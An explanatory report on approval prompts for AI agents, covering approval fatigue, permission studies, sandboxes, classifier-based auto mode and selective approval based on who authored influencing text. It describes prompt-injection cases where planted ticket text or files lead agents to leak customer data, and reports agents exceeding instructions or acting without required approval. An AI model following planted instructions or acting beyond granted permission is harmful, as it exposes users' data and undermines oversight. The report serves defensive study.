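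| What Omar needs to know | Answer in this case | Does a typical prompt include it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant will do | Post a reply on a ticket | Yes |
| Whose text led to the action | Dana's | No |
| Where the data came from | Another customer's record | No |
| Who will be able to read it | Dana | Only if Omar works it out from the ticket |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, because the mistake happened several steps earlier.

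Approval prompts from coding agents often show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents in the study. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups.

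Approval prompts may omit who wrote the content because developers usually design assistants for one user. Chen and colleagues note that standard chat formats put human input under a single "user" role. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found only one that addressed malicious users in a setting with several users or agents.

### How often people accept

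Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps often because they prefer a different approach.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. But many users have stopped looking at some requests, as Invariant Labs suspected. According to Anthropic's figures, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

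One remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox in which Claude can run commands freely, within limits on files and network connections. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this cut permission prompts by 84%.

A sandbox gives less protection when the assistant can do harm by posting a comment or changing a record on a platform it needs to access. Anthropic had a related problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, so a planted file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account there.

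### What controlled studies found

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action.

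Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and compared four prompt designs. The table includes their conventional design and their most informative one.

| Study and condition | People | Unwanted requests | Share of these approved | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 40.3% | About 8 seconds |
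| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, most informative prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people caught far more when unwanted requests were common. Such requests are rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's experiment is the most realistic in that respect. But its testers had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

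The comparison within Hossain and colleagues' study is more reliable. Adding the exact details of the action reduced approvals of malicious requests from 55.0% to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced them to 32.5%, but the median decision then took 38.6 seconds. The most informative design presented the same facts in a more useful order, and decisions took slightly less time. It is uncertain whether this design further reduced approvals of malicious requests, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer approvals to 3.8 more. Participants approved 85.8% of legitimate requests with this design, compared with 91.7% with the conventional prompt.

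### Prompts that show where data came from

Hossain and colleagues call their most informative design the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction verbatim, the exact action and recipient, and one sentence on where the data came from. In the invoice example, it would show the user that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Separate software records these facts, so planted text can't change them by misleading the agent.

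With this design, Omar could see that the reply contained another customer's data, but he might not see that Dana's text had led the assistant to fetch it. No published study appears to have tested an approval prompt that names the author whose text influenced the action. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing trust labels and where data came from, but leave the design to future work. They also warn that attackers might manipulate what a prompt displays.

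A platform with author records like Conflux's could build such a prompt. The prompt might tell Omar that the assistant had read a ticket by Dana, who can't open the record in question. In a thread with 30 commenters, naming only those who lack permission for the action would probably work better, since few people would read all 30 names.

### The cost of a day's approvals

A simple calculation shows how much depends on when the assistant asks and what it shows. It assumes that:

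- An assistant proposes 100 actions with consequences each day, for 250 working days a year.
- One action in 1,000 is harmful, or 25 a year, and all of these result from text by authors with few permissions.
- Such authors influence 20 of the 100 daily actions.
- A short prompt takes 15 seconds to answer. People catch 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that, as in Anthropic's experiment.
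- A detailed prompt takes 35 seconds, and people catch 75% of harmful requests, roughly as in Hossain and colleagues' study.

| When the assistant asks | Time per day | Harmful actions caught per year | Hours of checking per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time, short prompt | 25 minutes | About 3 of 25 | 38 |
| Only after influence by a low-privilege author, short prompt | 5 minutes | About 4 of 25 | 5 |
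| Only after influence by a low-privilege author, detailed prompt | 12 minutes | About 19 of 25 | 2.6 |

Asking users for approval less often saves a lot of time but helps them catch only slightly more harmful requests. Most of the improvement comes from the detailed prompt. The 75% figure is probably too optimistic for work in which harmful requests are rare.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tests selective approval on agents that use a command shell. The system tracks trust and secrecy labels on files and network data, and asks for approval only when an action would break a rule about those labels. Compared with asking about every action that a permissive sandbox couldn't guarantee to be safe, this cut approvals per completed task from 6.7 to 1.2 on office tasks and from 9.7 to 0.4 on a set of programming tasks. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first approval request was about the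 attack itself.

The agents also completed fewer tasks with Flowsh: 88.2% of the office tasks instead of 96.1%, and 67.8% of the programming tasks instead of 77.5%. The approver in these tests was a program that never made a mistake. Kim and colleagues say it is still unverified whether information about data flows helps real people decide what to approve.

Fewer prompts may not make people more careful, either. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved routine actions and left ten for each participant to decide on. This group approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic observed.

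The number of prompts avoided also depends on who writes the text. On a support desk, customers influence nearly every action, so an assistant that asked whenever a low-privilege author was involved would ask almost every time. Under a narrower rule, it would ask only when an author lacks permission for the particular action. It could then add a comment to Dana's own ticket without asking, but would need Omar's approval to open another customer's record. The assistant would ask where Conflux refuses, so Omar could still authorise a refund that Dana can't issue herself.

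Selective approval would miss a model's own mistakes. Like Conflux, it is also weak when authors are recorded wrongly or when colleagues misuse rights they have.

### Who does the checking

In ServiceNow's supervised mode, the user running the agent has to check its actions. In AppOmni's demonstration, the administrator would have had to notice that an update to one ticket contained text from another. The person who planted the instructions only had to write a ticket, and could easily write more.

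AI assistants don't always ask for approval, even when a permission setting requires it. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but under "Needs approval" it once created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and could use Gmail there without approval.

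Standing rules can settle some decisions in advance, but people often prefer to decide when the action comes up. Yan let 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. When asked about actions beyond the task, these participants approved 66.8% of them, more than either of the other groups did. The rules applied to kinds of action, not to authors, so a similar rule for sending messages would treat Dana's text and a manager's alike.

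Asking for approval is hardest when nobody is present while the assistant runs, as in GitLab's remote flows. Someone could review the proposed actions later, but a customer with an urgent problem would have to wait for a reply that the company meant to automate.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions, the classifier missed 17%.

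The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. This keeps text planted in the results from influencing it, but also hides where a value came from. In Omar's case, it could detect that he never asked for another customer's record, but not that the request came from Dana. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

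### Responsibility and routine consent

Wang, Li and Tian argue that people have to remain involved because a request such as "fix this bug" doesn't fully specify what the user would accept, so a model has to guess. An attacker may also be able to mislead a model that checks another model's work. Approval leaves the decision with someone who has the right to take the action. But they accept that frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines".

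*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. A log might then show that Omar approved the disclosure of a customer's data, although the prompt didn't identify the customer. Holding him responsible would be unfair because he didn't have the information he needed to make the decision.

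Companies can reduce the number of approval prompts by considering how easily people can recover from a mistake. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether they could undo an action and work out what had happened. An assistant could therefore add a label without asking, since a maintainer can remove it, but ask before sending a customer a reply that nobody can take back.

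Companies can also measure whether approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests mixing in test requests that contain a serious error and using software to block them before they take effect. A support desk that did this regularly could replace the catch rates assumed in the calculation with rates it had measured.
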